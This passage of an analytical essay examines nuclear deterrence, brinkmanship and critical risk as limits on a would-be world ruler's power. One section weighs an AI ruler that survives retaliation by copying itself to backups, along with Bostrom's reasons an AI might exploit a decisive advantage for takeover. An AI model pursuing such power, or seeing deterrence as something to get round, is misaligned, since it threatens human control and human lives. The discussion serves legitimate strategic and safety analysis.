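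A defender of the French view would reply that a shell is unnecessary if nobody dares to attack. Stirk quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis making a version of this point, that the result of nuclear weapons is "the equivalent of the primacy of defence". An aggressor that expects to lose its own cities gains nothing by conquest, so borders become safer even though nobody can physically defend them.

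Herz knew this argument and did not find it reassuring. Deterrence, unlike a wall, works only if the enemy makes the right decision. He wrote in 1957 that each side wants to behave rationally but can't be sure that the other will, so it has to plan for irrational behaviour. The other side knows this and plans for it in turn. Herz thought that policy would then depend on what each side believed the other believed, and so on, until no sane calculation was possible. Yet such a calculation has restrained the nuclear powers for about seventy years since. This is some evidence against him, though it does not show that the calculation will keep working.

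*European Security and the Nuclear Threat Since 1945* (Schlesinger, 1967) also describes the creation of powerful nuclear forces alongside the "partial disintegration" of the traditional system of nation-states in Europe.

In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back some of what he had written in his earlier essay, which, according to Stirk, he called somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality". Intercontinental missiles, for example, had made foreign bases less important to the superpowers, so they had less reason to station troops on other countries' soil. But he feared that it was almost too late for the territorial state to recover, and that the alternative was chaos, with no higher authority to replace the state.

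Herz's argument applies to a singleton as well as to the holders. Even a central authority with the largest army has no shell if a province can hit its capital with a missile. The province is safe from that army only because the authority cannot protect its own cities. A working missile shield would restore the authority's shell and leave the province as exposed as Leibniz's weak prince.

### Armed, disarmed and unarmed states

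Orwell's super-states were supposed to be permanent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) remarks that he, like everyone else in 1945, did not foresee that one of them would collapse. When the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, including about 1,900 for long-range missiles and bombers. The Ukrainian government had soldiers to guard the weapons, but it could not launch the missiles because the codes were in Moscow.

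Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons under American and Russian pressure. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to threaten or use force against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Freedman calls the memorandum a byword for ineffectuality, and Bass calls Ukraine a disastrous counterexample to the hope that states can safely disarm.

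Ukraine was never a holder in the sense used here, because it could not fire the warheads against Moscow's wishes, though it is often described as a nuclear power that gave up its sovereignty with its weapons. It had recognition with or without them, and it gained independence in 1991 while Russia still controlled the launch codes. It gave up the chance to become a holder. Freedman thinks it reasonable to assume that Ukraine could have made the missiles operational at some point, whatever their condition in 1991. It would have had to do so while Russia and the United States were both pressing it to stop. An operational Ukrainian arsenal would probably have made Russia more cautious in 2014, but nobody can say whether Ukraine would have reached that stage without a crisis first.

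The Soviet arrangement in Ukraine resembled the one that Wendt would allow in a world state, where warheads stay in a province but the province cannot fire them alone. It lasted until the Soviet government collapsed, which left Ukraine's leaders with weapons on their soil that they might in time have learned to use.

Libya had even less to give up, because its nuclear programme was at an early stage when Gaddafi abandoned it in 2003. Freedman thinks it unlikely that Libya would have had a bomb by 2011, when Libyans rebelled and, with support from NATO aircraft, killed Gaddafi. Freedman allows that a finished weapon might have made NATO doubt the wisdom of intervening, which supports North Korea's reading of the case as far as foreign attack is concerned. But the revolt began inside Libya, and a nuclear weapon would not have restored the loyalty of the cities that rebelled.

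The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that chemical and biological weapons offer less protection. American leaders said they believed that Saddam Hussein had both, and they invaded anyway. A government may therefore attack a state that it believes to have such weapons. Saddam turned out to have no usable stockpile, so the invasion does not show what the weapons would have done.

North Korea did acquire nuclear weapons, and nobody has invaded it. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the weapons, because its artillery could already hit Seoul before it had them. Its economy depends heavily on China, which in most recent years has accounted for more than nine-tenths of its recorded trade and supplies most of its oil. China voted for the severe United Nations sanctions of 2016 and 2017, which cut off much of North Korea's export income, and North Korea could not use its nuclear weapons to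 make other countries buy its coal. The sanctions did not make Kim disarm, partly because China has not wanted to press hard enough to bring down his government. Kim is free from foreign rule in Arendt's sense, but his country still needs China's goodwill to keep its economy running.

Britain's dependence is different because it concerns the weapons themselves. British submarines carry British warheads on American-made Trident missiles, drawn from a pool the two navies share in the American state of Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, so Britain is a holder today. But if the United States stopped maintaining the missiles, Britain would struggle to keep the force going for long. Something like this nearly happened in 1962, when the Americans cancelled the Skybolt missile Britain had planned to rely on, and Britain had to negotiate for Polaris missiles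 instead. Freedman says British governments may have shared some of France's doubts about the United States, but they always took care to present their force as a supplement to the American one.

Britain had been a nuclear power for four years at the time of the Suez crisis. The American government refused to support the pound until British troops left Egypt, and Britain withdrew them. British nuclear weapons were irrelevant because no one in Washington thought Britain would attack an ally over a loan. This made p effectively zero, so the size of D made no difference.

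Many countries without nuclear weapons are in less danger than some countries that have them. Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but not Estonia and Latvia, which were members and had comparable disputes with Moscow. Freedman takes this as evidence that alliances provide security. Japan and South Korea could build nuclear weapons but have so far chosen American protection. Gallois could answer that these countries still rely on nuclear weapons, which belong to a protector that may change its mind. The former British defence secretary Denis Healey joked that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that it took a 95 per cent chance to reassure the Europeans.

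That answer doesn't cover countries such as Ireland and Mexico, which have no nuclear arsenal and no formal nuclear guarantee but face no serious threat of conquest. They are safe mainly because no strong neighbour wants to conquer them. A province under a singleton could not count on this, because the ruler's whole aim would be to make it obey, and the province would have no foreign ally. Ireland's security shows that weapons are not necessary for sovereignty among friendly states, but it is little evidence of whether a province could stay independent of a hostile ruler without them.

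### A private person with a warhead

Every state with nuclear weapons also has land, citizens, an army and treaties, so it is hard to tell how much of its sovereignty comes from the weapons. Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) imagines a man who has such a weapon without the rest. Raven, a killer, travels with a hydrogen bomb in the sidecar of his motorcycle, connected to sensors in his skull so that it will go off if he dies. The private security forces that do much of the policing in the novel's America know this and take care not to upset him.

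Raven's situation is close to the one Orwell imagined, in which a bomb is as easy to obtain as a bicycle. Orwell thought that such a weapon might return humanity to barbarism or end national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Raven's bomb does weaken the authorities around him. They cannot safely kill him, however many men they have, and the trigger removes most of the doubt about what would happen if they did.

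Raven's protection still has gaps. A thief who stole his wallet would leave him alive, and Raven could use the bomb to punish the thief only by killing himself. A hotel might refuse him a room and gamble that he would not blow himself up over it. The bomb strongly protects his life, but it protects his property and comfort only to the extent that people fear he would set it off in anger.

Raven also governs nobody. He has no territory to tax and no courts, and no state has signed a treaty with him. He could threaten to destroy a town unless it obeyed him, but he would then be trying to compel it and would face the same difficulties as any other ruler. The townspeople might not believe him, and he would have to stay and watch them to make sure they complied.

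The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished immunity from power in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). If a city has no legal power to tax a church, the church has an immunity and the city has what Hohfeld called a disability, which are two descriptions of the same relation. The church's immunity does not give it any power to tax the city. The same distinction applies to force. If the ruler cannot make a holder obey a demand, the holder is immune from that demand but has not gained power over anyone.

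The claim that nobody can rule armed actors is therefore weaker than the claim that weapons make their holders sovereign. One man like Raven, with no subjects or country, would prevent a government from being a singleton in Bostrom's strict sense, because the government could not remove the threat he posed. To be sovereign in Leibniz's sense, he would also need subjects who obeyed him, and warheads are a poor way to get them. North Korea has such subjects because of its police and prisons, which existed long before it had nuclear weapons.

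A province's leaders are in a weaker position than Raven in one respect, because they have no trigger that works automatically when the ruler's troops cross the border. They would have to choose to fire, knowing how the ruler could retaliate, and the ruler might doubt that they would.

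## Whether retaliation is credible and whether the ruler fears it

The province's leaders may threaten to fire if the ruler's troops cross the border, but once the troops have crossed, firing would only make things worse for the province. Suppose that submitting would be a loss of 40 for the province, on a scale where total destruction is a loss of 100. If it fires at the capital, the ruler can destroy the province in return, raising its loss from 40 to 100. A ruler that expects the province's leaders to reason this way will expect them to submit, and will send the troops.

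*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) analyses this problem with a simple game. One player makes a threat, and the other decides whether to comply or resist. If the other player resists, the threatener can either punish them or accept it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, and it comes too late to change what the other player did.

Ellsberg thought a threatener could overcome this problem by binding itself irrevocably to punish, or by staking something it would lose if it didn't punish. It could also make the other player unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was.

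A province's threat to retaliate is more credible against a nuclear attack than against a tax. If the ruler has already destroyed the province, a surviving submarine crew cannot save anyone by firing, but it has little left to lose and may want revenge. The ruler therefore has a good reason to make limited demands, such as taxes, rather than attack.

Ellsberg doubted that retaliation between Russia and the United States would matter. According to the introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that soot from the original attack would block enough sunlight to starve most people in the attacker's country within a year. If so, an all-out attacker would suffer the damage D whether or not its victim fired back. But a ruler would need far fewer warheads to destroy one province, so the province can't count on the soot to do that much damage to the ruler.

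Gallois's theory of proportional deterrence only partly solves the problem of credibility. A threat of damage far greater than the attacker's possible gain can deter even an attacker who thinks retaliation is unlikely, but the attacker must still see some chance that the weapons' holder will fire.

The doctrine also suited France better than it would suit the last armed province in a nearly unified world. The Soviet Union did not need to control France. But a ruler that had subdued everyone else would complete its supremacy by subduing the province, which might be worth far more to it than the province's land and factories.

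### Leaving the outcome to chance

Schelling found a way to threaten nuclear war without having to decide to start one. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Pauly and McDermott's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) retells his illustration of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge, or dance on loose gravel, until the other gives in.

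When the ruler's troops arrive, the province could similarly take its warheads out of storage and send its missile trucks onto the roads instead of firing. Later it might allow the crews to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. Nobody in the province would want a war, but each step would make a crew more likely to mistake a broken radio for an attack. The danger would end if the ruler withdrew its troops or the province submitted.

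This competition in risk-taking is called brinkmanship. It changes what p measures, because the ruler no longer has to believe that the province's leaders would choose suicide, only that the crisis might go wrong while it lasts. The leaders can raise that risk in steps small enough for a sane person to take.

In Pauly and McDermott's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's naval quarantine put pressure on the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba by creating a chance of shooting at sea. During the crisis an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a Soviet crew shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to let the danger continue, although Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

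However, none of these accidents started a war by itself. Kennedy could have bombed the missile battery that shot down the U-2, but he chose not to. The political scientist Robert Powell, whom Pauly and McDermott quote, objected that Schelling's threat still "relies on a particular irrational act". After any accident, somebody has to decide to escalate. If leaders on both sides are rational and know that nuclear war would destroy them, they will find a way to stop, so the threat carries no risk of accidental war.

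Powell contrasted Schelling's approach with a "punishment model", in which leaders stay in control and inflict limited harm while threatening more. The province might fire one warhead at a remote naval base and keep nine aimed at cities. The threat to those cities would give the ruler a reason not to destroy the province. But the ruler could respond with its own limited strike, and it has many more warheads for further strikes. The province would also be relying on the ruler to show restraint just after the province had killed the ruler's sailors.

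Pauly and McDermott accept that someone must choose, but they deny that the choice will always be rational. Leaders under attack may be frightened, humiliated or eager for revenge. They may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, and some control their tempers better than others. On this account, retaliation is credible because the ruler cannot be sure how the province's leaders will feel if attacked. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, similarly argues that one leader might endure a great deal of harm without escalating, while another might react violently to a minor provocation that offended his personal honour.

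This is a good reason to think that p is above zero, but it gives the province little control over p, because its leaders can hardly control when they become enraged, though they can send out missile trucks one at a time. The essay also considers whether a ruler with much better AI could predict the leaders' decisions or manipulate them. According to the essay, this would probably work well on people without such help, but leaders with AI advisers of their own could resist manipulation.

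### Delegated and automatic retaliation

A holder can also take the decision away from frightened leaders in advance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani describes the "letter of last resort" that British missile submarines carry. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain the prime minister's order to fire. Winter-Levy describes a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to launch automatically if it detected that the national leadership had been destroyed. Pauly and McDermott say the Russians came closer than anyone else to building such a machine.

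These arrangements cover the destruction of a government, where the threat of retaliation was already fairly believable. They do not make it more believable that a province would retaliate over a tax demand. The province could in theory build a machine that fired whenever foreign officials crossed the border, but the ruler could test it by sending one unarmed official, and the province's leaders would have every reason to switch it off. A machine they could not switch off would make the threat credible, but it would also kill everyone if a hiker crossed the border by mistake.

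An automatic system can also fire by mistake, and the province bears that risk every year even if the ruler never threatens it. The risk of an accident restrains the ruler only to the extent that pressing a demand increases it. Suppose the machine has a 1 per cent chance of misfiring this year if the ruler leaves the province alone, and a 3 per cent chance if the ruler sends troops to enforce a demand. Dropping the demand lowers the risk by only two percentage points, so p in the inequality V > p × D must be the extra risk from pressing the demand. The 1 per cent risk that exists anyway gives the ruler no reason to hold back, and may even be a reason to get rid of the machine.

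Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds an extreme version of this effect in a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence. If a badly made system would ruin winner and loser alike, each competitor faces the same harm whether it wins or loses, so the harm cancels out when it decides whether to go first. Making the disaster larger therefore doesn't slow the competitors down. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that a large enough disaster can produce restraint if the competitors choose before the race has begun.

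Two would-be rulers could be in the same position if each expected the other to attack the province anyway, and if retaliation, for example with a contagious germ, would harm both equally. A ruler without such a rival can avoid most of the danger by stopping, so the size of D still matters to that ruler.

### Critical risk

How much danger each side will put up with depends on what it would lose by giving way. An actor in a stand-off can yield, or it can stand firm and hope to win, at some risk of disaster. Its critical risk is the probability of disaster at which the two choices look equally good:

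**critical risk = (win − yield) / (win − disaster)**

Each term is the value of that outcome to the actor. If r is the risk of disaster, standing firm is worth (1 − r) × win + r × disaster on average. Setting this equal to the value of yielding and solving for r gives the formula.

Suppose winning is worth 0 and disaster −100 to each side. The province would lose 40 by yielding, so its critical risk is 40 divided by 100, or 40 per cent. The ruler would lose only 5 by dropping the tax, so its critical risk is 5 per cent. If the province's manoeuvres raise the risk of disaster to 10 per cent, each side loses 10 on average by standing firm. That is more than the ruler would lose by dropping the tax but much less than the province would lose by yielding, so the ruler should drop the tax.

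The ruler's 5 per cent is the corrected break-even risk, V divided by V + D, with V at 5 and D at 95. The province's break-even risk is calculated the same way from its own stakes. Each side's losses are measured against its own disaster, so there is no need to decide whether the province would suffer more than the ruler in absolute terms. The province has the advantage because its loss from submitting would be a large fraction of its loss in the worst case.

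Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, introduced critical risk for a slightly different decision, in which a government must either launch a nuclear attack or wait and risk the enemy attacking first. The government's critical risk is the probability of an enemy attack at which it would be indifferent between attacking and waiting. Waiting corresponds to standing firm in the formula above, and attacking to yielding.

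Ellsberg used the idea to criticise placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack. But they would make an American first strike more damaging. Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack might be enough to make them strike. They might also become more suspicious, since the Americans would have more to gain by going first.

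A ruler that surrounded the province with missiles could make the same mistake. The province's leaders might see no point in retaliating after their own destruction, but still fire first if they thought an attack was coming. The ruler's extra weapons would then increase p.

### Resolve and military strength

Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the higher risk. The ruler in the example could have a hundred times as many tanks as the province and would still be the one to withdraw at 10 per cent, because tanks don't make the tax more valuable to the ruler or protect its capital from missiles.

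The example assumes that each side knows the other's critical risk. In reality the ruler would have to guess the province's, and the province would have good reason to exaggerate it. Powell modeled this uncertainty in the 1980s, beginning with *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). The two sides take turns choosing whether to give way or escalate, and every escalation adds to the risk of a disaster that neither wants. Each side knows its own resolve and estimates the other's from the other's actions.

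Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, concluded that it is misleading to call such a crisis a contest of resolve, because the more resolute state does not always prevail and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. The less resolute side could win if its opponent overestimated its resolve. For example, a province might submit at once if it wrongly believed that the ruler would accept a 60 per cent risk, even though the ruler would have backed down at 6 per cent. Greater resolve could hurt a state by deterring its less determined opponents, so that only those prepared to accept high risks challenge it.

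Schelling's account of brinkmanship gives military strength almost no role, which Powell later thought was mostly an assumption. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a challenger that chooses how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning on the battlefield but raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A ruler with a huge army might therefore send only a small part of it against a determined province.

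*Threading the Needle* (2025) is more optimistic about what a challenger can achieve within this trade-off. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success if, among other conditions, it has an operation that would work without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. For instance, a ruler might seize one of the province's islands while staying well away from its missiles.

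Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions whether using more force always adds to the danger. In his model, a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident at any moment, so the risk depends on how long it lasts. A war between equals drags on, while a very strong army can win before much goes wrong. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

**n / (n + α / (w(1 − w)))**

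Here w is one side's chance of winning the conventional war, n is the rate at which nuclear accidents happen, and α sets how fast conventional wars end. With α at 1 and n at 0.1, the probability of a nuclear exchange is 2.4 per cent if the two sides are equally strong (w = 0.5). It falls to about 0.5 per cent if the province has only a 5 per cent chance of winning. A ruler with overwhelming forces would thus face about a fifth of the risk faced by a ruler whose forces only matched the province's.

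The province could regain some of this by making accidents more likely. Schram says n is higher where launch decisions are decentralised or automated, and where armies fight near important nuclear sites. If the province raised n to 1 by giving every crew permission to fire, the probability would be about 4.5 per cent even in the one-sided war.

Schram thinks his model explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly, since a long fight would have left more time for Western intervention and a nuclear accident. But the Soviet Union also had ordinary reasons to want a quick victory, so Hungary is not strong evidence for his account. Schram accepts that Powell's model fits the Kargil War of 1999, in which India limited its operations against Pakistani forces. He also assumes that the prize is not important enough for anyone to deliberately use nuclear weapons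 over it. That may be true of an island, but a rapid attack on the province's capital could provoke a deliberate launch.

Nuclear superiority may also matter. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way, after controlling for conventional strength. He argues that this is because the superior state expects to suffer less in a war and so has more resolve. The sample is small, and its observations are not all independent because a crisis with several nuclear states contributes more than one pairing.

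In the tax example, if superiority reduced the ruler's disaster from −100 to −60, the ruler's critical risk would rise only from 5 per cent to 8.3 per cent, still well below the province's 40 per cent. To match the province, superiority would have to reduce the disaster to −12.5, which means preventing seven-eighths of the damage.

Actual governments may not calculate like this at all. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on Ellsberg's website, looks back at such models after the Vietnam War and concludes that they have limited and doubtful relevance to real crises. It finds that American officials shared some of the models' unrealistic assumptions, which helps explain why they adopted a policy of coercion that should have looked very unpromising. Officials did understand other complications that the theorists had ignored. Nobody could measure the percentages above during a crisis, so they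 are best read as showing the direction in which resolve and damage affect a decision.

### Rulers that can absorb the damage

Deterrence by retaliation assumes that the ruler minds losing its cities. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling says that coercion needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver who bullies his way through a junction relies on other drivers to value their cars and their limbs, and his threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

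Attacks already hurt human governments less than they hurt citizens. Schelling gives the example of the German bombing of London in 1940. The bombs terrified Londoners, but for Churchill's government they mainly reduced efficiency by disrupting transport and making people late for work. A few casualties would not change his decisions. The difference between governments and citizens has mattered less in the nuclear age, because nuclear weapons would kill so many people and so much of the government.

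It could matter again if a ruler did not need its people. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could spread its infrastructure widely and restore destroyed copies of itself from backups. Such an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and expand without opposition.

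For an AI like this, retaliation would mostly cause delay. If it cared equally about every year of a million-year future and needed twenty years to rebuild, retaliation would deprive it of 0.002 per cent of what it wanted. In the critical-risk formula, its payoff might be −2 from disaster and −5 from yielding. It would then refuse to yield even if retaliation were certain.

The essay's author replied that such agents would be willing to attack with a much smaller lead. A democratic state that cares about its civilians would have to be almost certain of winning without a catastrophe, while an authoritarian one might accept more losses. The author also worried about human governments whose economies run without human labour. Their leaders would no longer need workers or taxpayers, and if they were personally safe, they might be more willing to risk everyone else's lives. The author thought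 this more likely to lead to reckless bargaining, for example over territory on the Moon, than to a deliberate nuclear war.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave reasons to expect an AI to use a decisive advantage more readily than a state would. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises them, starting with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of one, but the American government did not launch it.

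An AI ruler might fear retaliation less than human rulers do because it might be less averse to risk. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. An AI might value additional resources as highly as the ones it already has. It would still need a 91 per cent chance of success to stake everything for an extra 10 per cent, so its attitude to risk would matter mainly when the possible gain was very large, such as control of the whole world.

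Bostrom also points out that human conspirators have to worry that their partners may turn on them after they seize power, whereas an AI could act as a single agent. That seems plausible for one system, but less certain for thousands of copies that have spent years in different places doing different work.

His remaining reason is that bombing twenty Soviet cities would have been a moral horror and very expensive. A state that could disarm every other country easily, without killing anyone, would have far less reason to hesitate. This applies to a human government as much as to an AI, because it depends on the ruler's technology.

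No AI today could withstand a nuclear attack. Copying a model's software is easy, but running it requires chips, power stations and cooling equipment, all of which people still build and maintain. An attack that destroyed the factories and killed the engineers could make the backups useless even if they survived. The objection becomes serious only once machines can rebuild their own industry from whatever is left after an attack.

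### What a holder could still threaten

Schelling says that a coercer must know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". If the ruler no longer fears losing cities, the province has to find something else that the ruler wants. It might threaten to wreck its own mines, factories and power stations before the ruler could take them. That would lower V, because there would be less worth taking. This would do little against a ruler that wanted the ore in the ground or only wanted the province to stop being a danger.

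The choice of weapon would also depend on whether the ruler is human or an AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state might turn to an engineered disease or a "salted" bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. These would terrify a human government, but an AI can't catch a disease and might not care about the people who would. Ordinary nuclear explosions would still destroy its chip factories, and one high above the ground could damage electronics over a wide area.

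The province could also threaten the AI's recovery. One surviving submarine could hold back some of its missiles and fire them months later, when the AI had begun to rebuild. The reader's comment rules this out by assuming that the enemy loses everything. If other powers remained, they might attack while the AI was weak. An AI with rivals therefore has reason to value its present strength even if it doesn't mind losses for their own sake.

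If the rulers are human and their economy is automated, the province could target the rulers themselves. Bunkers would make this difficult. Lalwani says that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. But a ruler who survived in a bunker would have to come out to enjoy his victory, and he might have family or friends who were not inside with him.

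Whatever the ruler fears, it must also give the province a reason to submit. If the province's leaders believed that an AI would kill them all after they gave up their warheads, yielding would mean a loss of 100, the same as disaster. Their critical risk would be 100 per cent, and they would lose nothing by fighting to the end. An AI that wanted to avoid even a small delay would have to convince them that they would live.

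## Which demands deterrence blocks

Leaders who expect to survive submission will judge each order by how much they would lose by obeying it. A province that would fight to keep its government in power might give way in a dispute over a customs form. The argument that nobody can rule armed actors therefore depends on its fifth premise, that the ruler would have to drop some demands that are essential to ruling. Testing this premise means working out which demands a nuclear threat blocks and whether a ruler could still rule without them.

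### Six demands in order of cost

The table ranks six possible demands by how much they would harm the holder, from most to least. The order is rough, since a ruinous tax can do more harm than the loss of a worthless strip of borderland.

| Demand | What the holder loses by obeying | When the ruler should believe a threat to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the weapons | Its means of resisting every later demand | When the ruler tries to take them by force |
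| Replace the government | The leaders' power, and perhaps their lives | When troops close in on the leaders |
| Cede territory | Land, people and prestige | When the land is central to the country |
| Pay a tax | Money, every year | Only if the tax is ruinous or troops come to collect it |
| Obey a safety rule | Some freedom in industry or research | Only if inspectors could also find the weapons |
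| Stop a war abroad | What it hoped to gain from the war | Seldom, unless defeat would bring down the government |

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that coercing a nuclear-armed state over matters such as territory or regime survival risks escalation. The order of the first two rows depends on who decides. A population might accept a new government more readily than the loss of its only protection. But the leaders give the order to fire, and losing office could mean prison or death for them, so they may care more about staying in power than about keeping that protection.

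Deterrence protects some territory better than other territory, depending on how much others believe the defender values it. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four regions of Ukraine, and President Putin promised to defend them by all available means. Ukrainian troops recaptured the town of Lyman the next day and the city of Kherson six weeks later, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Declaring Kherson part of Russia did not convince people that Putin valued it as much as Moscow.

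Hardly anybody would expect the province to bring about its own destruction over a 2 per cent sales tax. Getting local officials to collect the tax would be harder, but the ruler could instead tax what it can reach without them, such as the province's exports when they arrive in foreign ports.

A safety rule could benefit the ruler far more than it harms the province. If the ruler bans experiments that might release a deadly virus, the province loses some research but also becomes safer. V is high and p is low, so this is the easiest kind of demand to enforce. Border disputes are harder because the province loses whatever the ruler gains. But inspections can make even a safety rule hard to enforce. In the 1990s, American intelligence officers worked under cover in the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq for banned weapons. A province that remembered this might treat a request to visit its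 laboratories as a search for its warheads.

The ruler may not need the holder's cooperation to stop a war abroad, because the ruler can arm the victim or send troops to defend it. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but it did not win its war in Afghanistan or stop the United States from helping to arm the guerrillas there. It withdrew in 1989 after nine years of fighting.

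The first of Bostrom's two powers, preventing threats to the ruler's supremacy, depends on the demand at the top of the table. Deterrence blocks that demand most strongly, so the fifth premise holds for this power as long as the arsenal can survive an attack. The premise holds only in part for the second power, effective control. The ruler could not take the province's central territory or impose a crushing tax, but it might collect a light tax, enforce safety rules and keep the province from conquering its neighbours. This falls short of Bostrom's definition, though it is more than any international body does today.

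### Statistical studies of threats and crises

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examines more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for possible selection effects. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquest, and that a state using them to punish another would also harm itself. For example, a ruler that wants a province's taxes can't collect them if it destroys the province.

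In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises from 1945 to 2000 using the International Crisis Behavior data set. They found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear opponents than against nuclear ones. This comparison is the closest to the ruler's problem, because it indicates how much advantage a nuclear state loses when its opponent also has nuclear weapons. Crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons also tended to be shorter than crises in which neither side did.

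*Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009), by the same two researchers, found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. That fits the ranking above, since nuclear weapons seem to protect their holder from attack better than from crises.

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* and Sechser and Fuhrmann's study counted different things, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Kroenig looked at who won in 52 pairings of states, drawn from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at whether the target of a threat complied, and most of the threats they studied were between states without nuclear weapons.

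A state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that a crisis may contain compellent threats, deterrent threats, both or neither. If the ruler masses troops on the border and the province persuades it to withdraw them, the province has won the crisis but has only kept what it already had. Larger arsenals could therefore help states win crises and still be of little use for changing the status quo.

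The two sides also disagreed about data. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defended the crisis catalogue as well tested and accepted by other scholars. He called the results from the rival data set bizarre because conventional military power and the stakes of a dispute were poor predictors of who prevailed. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that signals sent during a crisis were much better predictors, and that modern theories of bargaining predict this result.

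Their reply depends on a selection effect. Suppose a ruler makes 100 demands. The province obeys 80 of them immediately because it loses little by doing so. The other 20 grow into crises, and the ruler wins five of them. A catalogue of crises would show a success rate of 25 per cent, although the ruler got its way 85 times out of 100. The catalogue includes only disputes in which neither side was willing to yield early, so it misses much of the effect that strength and stakes have on outcomes.

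Fanlo and Sukin (2023) apply this reasoning to arsenals in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*. They find that the state with more weapons is more likely to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when its arsenal is vastly larger. They argue that a state with a tiny arsenal will give way before a crisis starts, unless giving way would also threaten its existence. The weak states that enter crises are therefore the ones with the most at stake, and they will accept more risk than their opponents. Similarly, a ruler with thousands of warheads facing a province with ten would win many small disputes that nobody recorded, then meet fierce resistance over the demands at the top of the table.

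Downes and Glaser object, more basically, that most cases in these data sets contain no nuclear threat. They looked for occasions since 1945 when a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They found ten such threats in nine cases, and two of the threats were so vague or badly executed that they barely qualified. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis (where the Soviet Union also got some of what it wanted), and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

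Three successes in ten is a rate of 30 per cent, but the figure is very uncertain with so few cases. Even if the ten were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* objects to treating such crises as interchangeable data points, because one person's judgement kept at least one of them from going nuclear. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues, more mildly, that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so results naturally change with the cases and coding rules a researcher chooses.

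Downes and Glaser also distinguish threats the target could anticipate from those that surprise it. China knew about the Soviet arsenal before the 1969 crisis and had already taken it into account. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb, and had to reconsider a war it was already fighting. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help most in cases like Japan's. By this reasoning, missiles the province already knew about would do little to make it accept a ruler's new demand, while a weapon it had never heard of might help a good deal.

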